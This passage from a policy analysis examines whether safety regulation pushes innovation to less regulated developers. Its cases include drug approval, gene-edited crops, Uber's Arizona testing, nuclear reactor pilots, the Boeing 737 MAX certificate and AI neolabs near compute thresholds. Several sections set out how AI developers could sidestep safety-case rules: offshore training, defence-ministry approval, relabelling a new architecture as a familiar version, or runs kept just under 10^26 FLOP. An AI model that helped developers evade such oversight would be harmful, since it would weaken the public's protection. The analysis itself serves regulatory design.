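More than half of the innovating firms dropped out, and the four largest drug companies doubled their share of sales from new drugs while their share of the whole market hardly changed. The doubling came only in the last period. A lag is plausible, since by the early 1970s a new drug took eight to ten years to develop, but that period had only 76 drugs, so a few best-sellers could have raised the share substantially. Grabowski and Vernon also compared 51 firms of all sizes and found that, among the largest, sales from new drugs had begun to rise more than in proportion to firm size, so the result does not depend on the top four alone.

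### Selling abroad first

Large drug companies could also soften the law's effect by selling a drug in countries with lighter rules while it waited for FDA approval, which small companies mostly could not do. Grabowski and Vernon followed drugs discovered in American laboratories and introduced in Britain. In 1960–62, two thirds of these had reached the American market first. By 1972–74, about two thirds had reached Britain first, and most of those were still not on sale in the United States.

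Drug testing also moved abroad. Before 1966, fifteen large companies that accounted for 80 percent of American drug research spending did nearly all their first human tests at home. In 1974, they began about half abroad. The law also prohibited exports of drugs that the FDA had not cleared, which gave companies a reason to build foreign factories. Each of the eight leading innovators of 1967–71 had plants in at least eight foreign countries.

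Work did move beyond the reach of the stricter American rule in this case, but the same companies kept doing it. They still needed FDA approval to sell to Americans, so the rule still applied in the United States, while foreign patients were the first to take the drugs. The companies spent only 15.4 percent of their research money abroad in 1974, though that share had doubled within a few years. They kept most of the money in the United States partly because the FDA had been unwilling to accept foreign trial results, so they would have had to repeat the work.

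AI developers might find launching abroad first just as attractive, but the home country's rules would protect its residents less. A drug sold in London poses little danger to someone in Chicago, but a foreign user of a dangerous model could attack computers anywhere.

### How much of the decline the law explains

Peltzman's method attributes to the law the effects of anything else that changed in 1962 and was not in his model. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list other possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Thalidomide could have made companies and doctors more cautious without any new law. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that the number of adventurous drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Toxicology was also improving, and companies might have adopted its longer and more expensive tests to protect their reputations.

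The FDA suggested that researchers had used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s, and its commissioner pointed out that the number of new drugs was also falling in England, France and Germany. The timing gives this explanation some support, because American introductions of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's model accounts for that earlier fall and predicts a recovery that did not happen, but he had only 15 years of data to fit it to.

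The evidence counts against another objection, that only worthless drugs had disappeared. Experts whose ratings Peltzman collected classed fewer than 10 percent of new drugs as ineffective both before and after 1962. New chemical entities' share of drug sales also fell, from 20 percent in 1957–61 to 5.5 percent in 1967–71, which would be odd if the important ones had kept arriving at the old rate.

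Comparing the United States with Britain addresses several of the objections, because scientific difficulty and the memory of thalidomide affected both countries, but the American rules were much stricter. Peltzman noted that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Grabowski and Vernon report a fuller comparison, which they made with Thomas, of research spending per new drug. This spending rose in both countries but more in the United States, where they estimated that regulation alone had roughly doubled it.

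Even the British comparison probably understates the law's effect, because many British drugs came from companies with large American sales. If a drug was not worth taking through FDA approval, it might never have appeared in Britain either.

A doubling is a large effect, but one industry estimate had development costs per drug rising almost tenfold between 1962 and 1972, from $1.2 million to $11.5 million. Although the two figures measure somewhat different things, together they suggest that the law was one important cause among several. The law may also be only part of the reason the largest firms' share grew, and Grabowski and Vernon offer no British comparison for that trend. If drugs had become much more expensive to develop for scientific reasons, small companies would have dropped out even without the law.

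### Gene-edited crops in Argentina

Argentina eased approval for some gene-edited crops, a new type of product, but not for older genetically modified (GM) crops. Developers usually make a GM crop by inserting genes from another organism, while gene editing can alter a plant's own DNA without leaving foreign genes behind. Since 2015, developers in Argentina have been able to ask the government which rules apply to their product. *Global regulatory trends of genome editing technology in agriculture and food* explains that a biosafety committee considers whether foreign genes remain in the genome. If the committee decides that the product is not a GM organism, the developer avoids the GM approval process, although the committee can still ask for extra measures if the crop has unusual characteristics.

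Whelan, Gutti and Lema (2020), in *Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics*, compared the developers of GM and gene-edited products. For about two decades, every GM product that Argentina approved came from a multinational company, and one company accounted for 40 percent of them. The gene-edited products came mostly from small firms and public research institutes. *Evolution of the Canadian regulatory system for plant biotechnology* reports that multinationals' share fell from 90 percent to 9 percent in the first five years of the new policy, while the share of local companies and public institutes rose from 8 percent to 59 percent.

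The comparison makes the new policy look slightly better than it is, because many of the gene-edited products were unfinished projects whose developers had asked for a preliminary ruling. A small laboratory can request such a ruling long before it can afford to bring a crop to market. Whelan and colleagues, some of whom worked in the government's biotechnology directorate, call their findings preliminary.

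The technique changed along with the rule, and *Genetically engineered products* (Fernandes, Vicien and Capalbo, 2022) credits both. It describes gene editing as faster and more precise than the older methods, and it also says that varied approval requirements left GM crops to companies with enough money to meet them. Comparing gene-edited products that fell outside the GM process with those that fell under it could separate the two causes, but Argentina had only a few that fell under it, and Whelan and colleagues left them out.

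A few details suggest the rule mattered. Researchers have repeatedly used genetic modification to make crops resistant to fungus, but none of these crops was on the market by 2020. Some specialists blame this on the difficulty of approval. The much smaller group of gene-edited products already included a fungus-resistant crop. Developers also made heavy use of the preliminary rulings, presumably because a firm that knows its approval costs in advance can raise money more easily.

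Canada's experience suggests that a cheap technique and a clearer rule are not always enough to bring large gains for local developers. Small firms gained ground there too, but local companies and public institutes gained much less than in Argentina. The Canadian policy had been complete for only about two years, and public plant breeders had long regarded regulation as an obstacle and had trouble raising capital. Argentina's government made support for local biotechnology one of its stated principles in 2020, according to *Experiences, learnings and perspectives in the regulation of agricultural biotechnology*. That was too late to explain the first gene-edited products, though earlier governments may have helped in similar ways.

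The lighter burden therefore probably explains a substantial part of why the set of developers is wider, but nobody has measured how much. Most of the gene-edited work seems to have been new rather than displaced. Approvals of GM crops continued to rise after 2015, so there is no sign that the multinationals abandoned projects for small firms to pick up.

### French firms just below a threshold

A developer close to the coverage threshold of an AI law has a reason to stay below it. Researchers can study how strong such an incentive is in France, where a company's obligations under employment law increase sharply when it reaches 50 employees.

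*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Firms usually innovate more when demand for their products grows, but this response was much weaker just below that threshold. A firm with 48 employees that invents something useful may need to hire, and the extra obligations that start at 50 employees then reduce its gain from the invention. An earlier version of the study estimated that the regulation reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4 percent. About four fifths of the economic loss came from firms innovating less, and the rest from having fewer or smaller firms.

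A shift of AI development to small developers limits itself only if they grow past the threshold where the rules apply, and the French results suggest that some would avoid growing. Those developers would stay outside the rules for longer but do less new work, which doesn't really fit the warning that development will move to small firms.

The effect in France was limited to incremental innovation. The economists explain in a piece for the Cato Institute that a firm that expects to pay the regulatory cost anyway will aim for a big success rather than one that takes it just past 50 employees. A new type of AI system is closer to radical than incremental innovation, so the threshold might hardly affect it.

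The comparison is also loose because the French rules concerned employment, and obligations that weigh on a company of 50 people might be trivial for an AI developer with $500 million in revenue. Rinehart's highest estimate of the cost of complying with the RAISE Act was about 0.1 percent of that revenue, too little to make a company turn down growth. A full safety case would give it more reason to do so. AI developers can also control the computing used in a training run much more precisely than French manufacturers can control their size, so some might plan runs that finish just under 10^26 FLOP.

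### When nobody can sell without approval

Every company, however small, needs the FDA's permission to sell a high-risk device or a new drug in the United States, so a firm that cannot afford the process does not lose the work to an exempt domestic competitor. It can drop the product, sell the idea to a larger company or try another country, though Grabowski and Vernon's figures suggest that large companies are also better at moving abroad. Approval burdens of this kind tend to concentrate work in large firms, as Huber's argument about fixed costs predicts, rather than push it to less regulated developers.

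The evidence for concentration is strongest for established devices, where Rogers saw small firms return once the regulatory burden fell. It is weaker for new types of product, because the pioneering firms Stern studied and the drug companies of the 1960s faced high scientific and commercial costs as well as regulatory ones. None of the studies gives a displacement rate, because a rule that covers every seller leaves almost no one outside it to take over the work.

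A legislature that required a safety case from every AI developer should therefore worry more about the market shrinking to three or four companies than about work moving to small laboratories. Exempting small developers, as California and New York do, avoids most of that concentration but leaves a group of uncovered developers that work could move to. The way the law classifies products can have the same effect. Argentina's new rule shows that small firms will move into product classes that are regulated less, although in that case the government had decided that the products needed less scrutiny.

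In digital health, some people in the industry think that careful firms have given way to less careful ones. *Stuck in translation*, an interview study, reports the view that drug companies have stricter processes for acting responsibly but hold back because the rules are unclear, which leaves more of the field to start-ups. The head of one start-up said that others had advised avoiding heavily regulated routes as far as possible. Some participants thought that many innovators launch products without ever contacting a regulator. These are opinions, partly from drug companies, and the passage doesn't count the projects that moved from drug companies to start-ups. A firm can also avoid the rule in question by describing its product differently, which is much harder for a heart valve or a new drug that needs FDA approval.

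## Cases in which developers moved, chose another regulator or kept to an old design

Approval statistics seldom show why a company chose one route over another, but official investigators can sometimes find out because they question staff and read internal documents. Their reports on a self-driving car and an airliner describe two different responses to a safety rule. Since 2025, some American reactor companies have instead gone to a different regulator.

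### Uber leaves San Francisco

In December 2016, Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without the permit that California required for testing autonomous vehicles. It argued that it did not need one because a person in each car was always ready to take over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars (Los Angeles Times, *Uber moves its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration*, 2016). Uber could have applied for the permit, as about 20 other companies already had, but it trucked the cars to Arizona, which did not require one. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had been promoting his state on social media as an alternative (Galvan, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*, 2016).

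In 2015, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, issued an executive order that let companies test automated cars in the state as long as someone inside or outside the car could direct it if necessary. He also set up an oversight committee, which met only twice. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reports that a representative told federal investigators the committee thought many other states' laws stifled innovation without adding much safety. State officials collected no safety information from the companies. By early 2018, Uber had 40 test cars and 254 operators in Tempe, next to Phoenix.

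### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

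The software detected the imminent collision too late to avoid it, and Uber had programmed the software not to brake hard if braking could only soften the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The operator, who was supposed to take over, was streaming a television show on her phone.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and blamed Uber for the conditions that allowed it. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. It could check video of its operators but rarely did. CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016) noted that Uber had planned to put two people in the front of each car in San Francisco, but in autumn 2017 the company removed the second person, which let it run more cars. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs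 and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight as contributing factors.

California's permit would probably not have prevented the crash. Its conditions included operator training, prior testing in controlled conditions, and an operator who actively monitored the car. Uber gave its operators at least three weeks of training and banned phones, so on paper it already met much of this. Uber also obtained a California permit in March 2017, less than three months after leaving the state, and still held it at the time of the crash.

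Without California's rule, Uber would almost certainly have kept the 16 cars in San Francisco, with the same managers and software. It might have expanded to Arizona anyway, since it was already testing in Pittsburgh and wanted more sites. San Francisco's traffic is slower than Tempe's, but the city has far more pedestrians, so it's hard to say whether the move made a death more likely.

The NTSB recommended that Arizona require each developer to submit a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and that experts review the plan before the state granted a permit. This would have been closer to a safety case than California's permit was. A reviewer might well have asked why Uber had switched off the emergency braking. But Uber had at first refused to apply for California's simpler permit, and it would have had more reason to avoid this one.

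Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. In November 2019, when the NTSB adopted its report, Arizona still had no approval process for tests with a person in the car. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, had responded to the crash by publishing guidance and offering a voluntary permit. All six developers testing there applied for the permit, and state officials told the NTSB that companies valued it as a stamp of approval. This gives some support to the idea in Martinez-Miera and Repullo's banking model that firms may choose regulation to get the certificate.

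### The companies that took the permits

By late January 2019, California had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator in the car. Only Alphabet's Waymo had permission to test without one, and it had not started. Yet Waymo also used Arizona's lighter rules. It first launched its service in Phoenix in 2020, according to EVMagz, and has offered fully autonomous rides in San Francisco since 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Drug companies similarly sold new drugs in Britain before selling them in the United States.

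By November 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 American cities. In February, the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* listed the first ten: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Miami, Orlando, Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. Waymo later added Nashville and Las Vegas. It also added Denver, San Diego and Tampa, as *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported in September.

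Tesla's driverless taxis serve riders only in Texas and Florida, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Kara Kockelman, an engineering professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told the station that Tesla and Waymo started offering rides in Austin because the state's rules are permissive and the city is friendly to new technology. But Tesla also applied for a permit in Nevada, where regulators in August authorised it to run up to 5,000 driverless cars in the Las Vegas area during its first year, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). They also approved Waymo and a third company, Aviari, for up to 1,000 each.

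Waymo has far more driverless taxis than Tesla despite California's requirements. In September, it had more than 4,000 and Tesla had just over 200, according to Boston 25 News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears*. But Waymo started years earlier, so its lead is not evidence that the permits helped. Tesla's fleet is growing fast. By November, more than 1,500 of its autonomous vehicles were on the Texas register, up from 42 in May.

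Stricter treatment in one state has not always led Waymo to shift its driving to others. In November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways because its cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets too, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo uses the same software in many cities, so a fault in it would probably affect cars in other states too, and continuing there would have been a large risk.

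Trucks are a clearer example of a rule causing work to move. California banned self-driving trucks over 10,000 pounds until April 2026, so Aurora and Kodiak, which both have bases in the state, worked on roads in Texas. Both applied for permits within weeks of the ban ending. By August, Kodiak was testing trucks around its Mountain View office, according to Dnistran's *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California*. Texas has long freight routes and might have attracted the companies anyway. A ban also differs from a safety-case requirement, because no evidence of safety would have allowed the trucks onto Californian roads.

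Texas has also narrowed the gap between the states. Its lawmakers passed rules that require operators to register with the state and write emergency plans with local law enforcement, Texas Public Radio reports. A company that moves to avoid a rule may therefore get only a few years of lighter regulation.

### Reactors that do not fit the rules

A company that wants to build a nuclear power plant in the United States normally needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). All the country's commercial nuclear plants cool their fuel with ordinary water, and the NRC wrote many of its rules with such plants in mind. One of the worst accidents in a water-cooled plant starts with a broken pipe. The water is under high pressure, so it escapes as steam, and the fuel can overheat. NRC rules therefore require emergency cooling and limit how hot the metal around the fuel may get.

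A reactor cooled by liquid sodium runs at close to normal air pressure, so it can't lose its coolant in this way. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. The developer has to explain why a rule about high-pressure water should not apply, propose a replacement, and produce evidence about sodium, which may take years of experiments. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so the developer also pays while reviewers learn about the design. This is an example of the novelty premium, since the developer of another water-cooled plant can rely on existing rules and decades of operating records.

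In December 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave Kairos Power a construction permit for a test reactor cooled by molten salt, the first such permit for a reactor without water cooling in more than 50 years. The NRC had rejected another company, Oklo, in January 2022. Oklo had applied to build a small reactor of a different unusual type but had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety equipment. In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write rules by the end of 2027 that would suit any type of reactor.

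### Going to the Department of Energy

The Department of Energy can authorise some research and test reactors without an NRC licence. On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered it to start a pilot programme for reactors outside the national laboratories, with a goal of at least three reactors reaching criticality (a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction) by July 4, 2026. The department selected 11 projects that August, according to Rigzone's *4 US Advanced Nuclear Reactors Successfully Demonstrated, DOE Says*.

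Developers beat the target. Antares and Valar Atomics reached criticality in June, and Deployable Energy followed under a related programme. Aalo Atomics did so on July 4 with a sodium-cooled reactor, according to Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026). The NRC had rejected an earlier application from Oklo for a different reactor. Oklo then became the fifth developer to reach criticality, with a reactor called Groves that it built on private land, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality*. Aalo reached criticality eight months after breaking ground, and Oklo took less than a year.

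These chain reactions were only an early step towards a working power station. Valar's test was "zero-power", according to World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program*. The reactor produced almost no heat, so the test reveals little about how a new cooling system would cope at full power. In June, Antares expected its reactors to be producing electricity by 2027, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear developers race for Trump goal of 'criticality' before July 4 deadline*.

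The Department of Energy calls its new route "a shining example" of regulatory reform, but the department is both promoting these reactors and deciding whether they are safe enough. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the commission did both jobs. But the department still reviews the designs, so its route is very different from having no regulator.

A company that wants to sell electricity will generally still need an NRC licence. However, another order Trump signed the same day told the NRC to create a faster route for designs the Department of Energy had tested, and not to revisit risks the department had already addressed. A quick decision about a test reactor could therefore become part of the case for a commercial one.

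Some of these developers might have chosen the department even if NRC licensing had been cheap, because the department could offer laboratory sites and had a presidential deadline to meet. Without the department's route, better-funded developers would probably have gone to the NRC, as Kairos did, and others would have waited. Nobody has yet shown that the change of regulator made the work more dangerous, and a few months of low-power operation would be far too little to show whether it did.

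### A new aircraft on an old certificate

Boeing stayed with its usual regulator and an old design. A new type of aircraft needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and its maker has to meet the safety rules in force when it applies. For a changed version of an existing type, the maker can follow older rules for parts that the change does not affect, and sometimes for other parts if meeting the latest rule would be impractical or would add little safety. The FAA has said that approval usually takes five to nine years for a new type and three to five for a changed one. A changed version also saves airlines money, because pilots of the older version may need only a short course on the new one.

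The FAA approved the first 737 in 1967 and the 737 MAX in 2017, as an amendment to the same certificate. The MAX had larger engines, which sat higher and farther forward and changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time and pushed the nose down repeatedly when that sensor gave false readings. Two aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

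Several official inquiries examined the FAA's approval of the aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of a House of Representatives committee, found that Boeing had strong reasons to make the MAX look familiar. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and more pilot training. They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

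The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign regulators, reported in 2019 that FAA staff had received information about MCAS in fragments. It also thought the process for changed aircraft included too little examination of how one change could affect the whole aircraft.

In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation concluded that treating the MAX as a new type would not have led to stricter scrutiny or a safer aircraft. Even with a new type, Boeing could have made the same mistaken assumptions about how quickly pilots would react to a fault. But pilots of a new type would have needed full training in any case, so Boeing would have had much less reason to play down MCAS. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including a badly calibrated sensor, so the choice of certificate was at most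 one cause among several.

Boeing might have built the MAX even if a new certificate had cost no more than an amended one. It had considered a new aircraft, but in 2011 Airbus was selling large numbers of its A320 with new engines, and American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. A modified 737 was faster to design as well as to certify. The lower cost of approval probably influenced how Boeing described the new parts more than whether it built a new aircraft.

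No work moved to a less regulated manufacturer, but Boeing still had a reason to avoid novelty where it could and to play down any it couldn't avoid. Companies that get medical devices cleared by showing they are similar to older ones have the same incentive.

### Cases without accidents

People remember Uber's move to Arizona because a woman died there, and the history of the 737's certificate because two aircraft crashed. Most companies that got California permits tested their cars without a federal investigation, so much less is known about how they made their decisions. Many other modified versions of older aircraft, including the A320 with new engines, have good safety records, and no congressional committee has searched their manufacturers' documents for signs that they played down a new system.

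The evidence on the reactor case is biased in the opposite direction, because most of the information about the pilot programme comes from the Department of Energy and the companies, which have much more reason to publicise a success than a delay.

These cases are therefore much better evidence that developers can respond in these ways than of how often they do. Calculating a displacement rate for self-driving cars would require counting every company that wanted to test in California, including any that went elsewhere without applying. The 62 permits suggest that Uber's refusal was unusual, but they don't cover companies that never applied.

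### The same choices in AI

An AI developer could follow Uber's example and train or test a new type of system in a place that does not require a safety case. It could rent computing power there instead of moving equipment. Moving would help less if the developer wanted to sell the system in Europe, because the EU's duties would still apply. It would help more with research and internal use, if the safety-case rule covered them. Some AI companies have instead kept finished products out of a region, which is closer to Tesla's decision to carry riders in only two states.

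A developer can choose another regulator only if a second authority has the power to approve the work. For AI, that authority seems most likely to be a defence ministry, and the EU's AI Act already exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. A developer with an unfamiliar architecture could test it under a defence contract and later offer the results to a civilian regulator. That might be reasonable if the ministry's assessment was demanding, but secrecy would make that hard for outsiders to check.

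Large developers would probably find Boeing's response the easiest to copy. A company could release a new architecture as the next version of an existing product, compare it with the previous version, and describe the unfamiliar part as an improvement to something reviewers had already accepted. Outsiders could see the 737's bigger engines, but they usually can't see inside an AI model. The EU's Code of Practice limits such comparisons when the architecture differs, but the limit depends on what the provider knows and discloses. A developer could also honestly overestimate how similar the two versions are, as OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests.

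A regulator that watched only for companies leaving would miss this response, since the work would stay with a covered developer. The regulator could even encourage it if its rules made comparing a new system with an old one far cheaper than fully assessing the new one. At Boeing, a similar difference in cost gave employees a reason to describe MCAS as part of a system the FAA already knew.

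## Who is building new kinds of AI system, and whether the rules reach them

Since 2024, investors have put billions of dollars into neolabs, young companies that hope to reach advanced AI by a different route from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Radical Ventures, which has invested in several, counts more than 40 and puts their funding at $40 billion. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that The Economist counted 29 with $23 billion, and found that fewer than 35 percent had a commercial product. The two counts probably use different definitions of a neolab.

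Some neolabs build fairly conventional systems. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati co-founded, offers a service for customising models and has released Inkling, a large model of a familiar design. Companies that may be building a new type of system matter more for displacement.

### Three laboratories with unfamiliar methods

AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) has its headquarters in Paris and staff in New York, Montreal and Singapore. Yann LeCun, who had led AI research at Meta, started it after he left Meta in November 2025. Sacra's *AMI Labs*, an analyst's profile, reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that the founders had planned to raise €500 million and raised €884 million.

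AMI is working on world models, which learn from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen next, for example that a cup near the edge of a table may fall. A chatbot's model learns to predict the next word of a text instead. AMI's design predicts a compressed description of the next scene rather than every pixel, so it can leave out details that nobody could forecast. A robot could use the model to compare the likely results of several movements before making one. AMI was still doing basic research in March. It plans to sell access to its models and to let customers run copies themselves.

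An assessor would learn little about such a system from most tests for language models, because it cannot sit a biology exam and would not write out its reasoning. However, the assessor could check its predictions against what happens, which is easier than judging whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon. In a statement quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, AMI says it wants its systems to be "controllable and safe", but this aim includes no detail about testing.

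Product rules may reach AMI's technology even if frontier AI laws don't. AMI's healthcare partner, Nabla, hopes to build systems that the FDA could certify. Sacra expected the EU's requirements for AI in regulated products to help AMI, because industrial customers would want systems whose behaviour they could document. The EU has since postponed those requirements by a year, to August 2028.

Ineffable Intelligence, in London, is trying to build superintelligence with reinforcement learning, a method its founder, David Silver, worked on at Google DeepMind. In April 2026, the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest first round of venture funding to date, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Large developers mostly use reinforcement learning to improve a model that has already learned from human writing. Silver instead wants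 systems to learn from their own experience, and he calls human data a fossil fuel, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*.

A system that had never learned from human writing would have no obvious reason to think in a human language. Assessors might then lose the readable reasoning that OpenAI's monitoring relies on. Ineffable had released no model, paper or product by October, according to FutureSearch, and its safety practice is unknown. It confirmed to Kahn that it had hired six senior people but declined to say more. Its investors include Google, Nvidia and the British government's Sovereign AI fund, so the government has a financial interest in a company that a future British law on frontier AI might cover.

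Safe Superintelligence, with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, has kept its method secret. When NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in the laboratory in July, it mentioned only "a new research direction" and said NVIDIA chips would let the laboratory increase its computing power tenfold. *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026) cites a single source for the $5 billion figure. That investment would bring the total raised to about $8 billion, although Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion. Globes thought a launch might be near, but it had not happened by October.

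In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence promises to advance capabilities as fast as possible while "making sure our safety always remains ahead". The company does not explain there how it would measure safety or what result would make it stop. It also argues that having no products to sell protects its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. This is a plausible advantage over OpenAI, which has to weigh each delay against its sales. But without customers, Safe Superintelligence's investors are the only outsiders it needs to convince that its system is safe.

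Other neolabs have chosen different methods. Core Automation and Adaption Labs want models that keep learning after release. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, so does Oak Lab, co-founded by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed. Inception Labs' models generate whole blocks of text and refine them, while most models write one piece of a word at a time. World Labs already has a product, Marble, which builds explorable 3D scenes from pictures and video.

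### The same ideas inside large companies

Large developers, like the neolabs, are working on these approaches. Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video. The model can plan a robot's movements in situations it was not trained on, and it came from the same line of research that AMI is now pursuing. Sacra considers Google DeepMind to be AMI's largest rival. DeepMind has adapted its Gemini models to control robots and works with manufacturers such as Boston Dynamics. Nvidia has invested in AMI and offers its own world models, called Cosmos, to the robotics companies that AMI hopes to serve.

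The large companies also do a lot of reinforcement learning, though usually on top of a language model. DeepMind built AlphaStar, which beat the best human players of the strategy game StarCraft II, and three of the people who worked on it with Silver have joined him at Ineffable. Jeff Dean left Google to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate machine-learning research. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they are trying to automate research too. Outsiders don't know what Safe Superintelligence is building, so its work can't be compared with that of the large companies.

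Meta and DeepMind may still be investing less in these ideas than their departing researchers wanted. Sacra describes world models as one of many lines of research at Meta. Low investment would be an ordinary reason to leave, although a costly rule would also stop a marginal project most easily.

### Computing thresholds and revenue thresholds

Some duties apply to any developer that trains a model with enough computing power, whatever its revenue. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and, for incident reports and model reports, 10^26 FLOP in California. California's requirement for a safety framework and all of New York's law apply only to developers that also have revenue above $500 million. Britain has no law of this kind.

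| Laboratory | Money raised | Released by October 2026 | Training compute against 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | Annual revenue against $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | No model | Unknown | Almost certainly below |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | Nothing | Unknown | Almost certainly below |
| Safe Superintelligence | About $8 billion | Nothing | Unknown | Almost certainly below |
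| Thinking Machines | At least $2 billion | Inkling models, customisation service | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reflection AI | About $4.6 billion, less than half of it firmly confirmed | Beam 1.0, a model anyone can download | Unknown | Unknown |

The funding totals for the last two come from FutureSearch. The compute column is effectively blank because none of these laboratories is known to have published how much computing it has used for training. Outsiders can therefore only guess from a laboratory's chips whether it has passed a compute threshold.

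Passing a compute threshold also matters less for a laboratory that releases nothing, because California's model report and the EU's duties both depend on release. Safe Superintelligence says its only product will be a safe superintelligence. If it keeps to that plan, it could build a very powerful system and use it internally while owing the public little beyond incident reports. A safety case required only at release would come too late for such a company, as Feakins and colleagues would expect.

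### Crossing a compute line without any revenue

Suppose a laboratory has a 28-megawatt site with 20,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The number of chips and their speed are assumptions. Together the chips perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second, so the time needed for 10^26 FLOP is:

10^26 / (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

The same site would reach 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks. Assuming also that chips rent for $2 an hour, the longer run would cost about $140 million. AMI and Ineffable have each raised more than seven times that. Either company could therefore pay for a run above California's compute threshold without having sold anything, and would still be exempt from the safety framework and from New York's law.

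The 28-megawatt figure is FutureSearch's median forecast for AMI at the end of 2028. FutureSearch first published its forecasts in August 2026 and has since updated them. The table applies the same assumptions to its figures for all five laboratories. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Laboratory | Forecast power at the end of 2028, in megawatts | Days to 10^26 FLOP at the median | Days across the range |
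|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | 28 (3 to 210) | 145 | 19 to 1,350 |
| Reflection AI | 120 (10 to 600) | 34 | 7 to 405 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 160 (25 to 750) | 25 | 5 to 162 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 290 (60 to 1,090) | 14 | 4 to 68 |
| Thinking Machines | 900 (150 to 1,800) | 5 | 2 to 27 |

A laboratory would need longer than this if it used only part of its site for the run, as most would, and less if newer chips did more work for the same power. At the bottom of the range, AMI would need almost four years and would probably never try. At the median, all five could pass 10^26 FLOP within five months, so most well-funded neolabs will probably be able to reach the compute thresholds by 2029. They may not need that much computing, since some of them chose their methods partly because they doubt that scale is enough.

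A model above 10^26 FLOP isn't necessarily dangerous either. FutureSearch's median date for a first frontier model is April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence, October 2036 for Ineffable and June 2039 for AMI. If those dates are right, exempting these companies does little harm for now. But the range for Safe Superintelligence starts in November 2027. FutureSearch also judges laboratories that release models by their rank on public leaderboards, which it admits cannot measure AMI's world models. And it expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence first, which favors later dates for every challenger.

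### Systems that gain ability without a large training run

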